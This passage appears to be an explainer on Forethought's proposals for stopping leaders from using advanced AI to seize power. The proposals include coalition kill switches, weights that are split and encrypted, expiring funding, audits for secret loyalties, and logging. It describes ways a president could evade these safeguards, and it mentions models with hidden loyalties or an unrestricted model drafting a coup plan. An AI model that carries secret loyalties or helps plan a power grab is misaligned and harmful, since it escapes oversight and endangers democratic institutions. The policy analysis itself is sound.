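The objection is right about the project but somewhat overrates competition. A government can end competition too, and would do so by creating a state-run project. Officials took Fable 5 off the market at short notice while its developer was still private. The objection is a very good reason not to start such a project, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are useless if a government starts one anyway.

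One option is to give some of the power to people the president cannot fire. Under Forethought's Intelsat-style plan, foreign partners would vote on major decisions and hold kill switches. Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks. In another version, which Washington might accept more easily, each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if the others break the agreement. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders.

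A determined president could try to get around these safeguards too. Somebody must reassemble the weights before a model can run, and half the computing power would be on American soil, so officials might be able to make a full copy. He could also withdraw from the treaty, but everyone would know, and he would lose the partners' money and perhaps their chipmaking equipment. Unlike a purely domestic safeguard, the treaty would carry a penalty that the president can't control.

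The second reply is to settle the rules before the project has any power. Congress has the most leverage at the beginning, because a full takeover would almost certainly need a new law. Congress could, for example, fund the project for only two years at a time. If the project were permanent and the president wanted to keep it, opponents would need two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, to end it over his veto. If its funding expired every two years, either chamber could end the project by declining to renew the funding.

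Expiry dates have a poor record, since Congress has usually renewed the Defense Production Act when its deadline came. Even if the project's legal authority ended, the government could keep a copy of the weights unless the law required it to destroy them in front of outside observers. Still, a renewal vote would give Congress a regular occasion to demand evidence it might not otherwise get.

The project's design would have to exist before the crisis. Forethought expects that a government would set up a project in a hurry and use whatever plan was available, so it wants somebody to draft one now, with expiry dates, compulsory outside audits and oversight that works with classified material. Drafting it would take few resources and would be useful even to people who hope the plan is never needed.

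Revocable safeguards can also stop leaders who aren't determined to seize power. Forethought suggests that many leaders would consider it only if an easy opportunity appeared. Such a leader might get the idea from an unrestricted model that had worked out a plausible plan. A rule that kept those models out of the leader's office could prevent the attempt, even though the leader could have repealed it. Nobody has evidence on how many would-be autocrats are this opportunistic. But removing a safeguard takes time and alerts people, which helps anyone who wants to resist.

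### What would help if developers stay private

Many of these safeguards would be useful whether or not the state runs the project. Audits for secret loyalties, divided training teams and models that refuse to help with a coup would protect against a chief executive as well as a president. An independent investigator and protection for whistleblowers would help in either case. Limits on computing growth or automated research would need a law that binds every developer.

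Some rules would work better with private developers than in a state-run project. The armed forces could buy from several independent suppliers, and contract terms are a stronger check when the supplier is a separate company that can refuse to change them, as Anthropic did with its last two limits.

Logging matters just as much in this case, because companies often can't see what the government does with their models. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid the supplier to keep any data. A company that bans mass surveillance may then never learn whether anyone broke the rule, so the government has to keep the logs itself and show them to Congress or a court.

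A few of the ideas would not transfer to private companies. The First Amendment protects their right to lobby and advertise, so Congress couldn't limit those activities as it could for a state project. A partnership in which other countries vote would also make little sense for half a dozen competing firms.

Employees are in the best position to act now. Forethought suggests that researchers at AI companies sign individual pledges not to work on certain uses of AI, which would avoid the antitrust problems of an agreement between companies. It takes the idea from the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists helped found in 1945 and which supported the 1946 law putting atomic energy under civilian control. The pledges would have influence only while rival companies compete for these researchers, which is a reason to organize the pledges before any merger.
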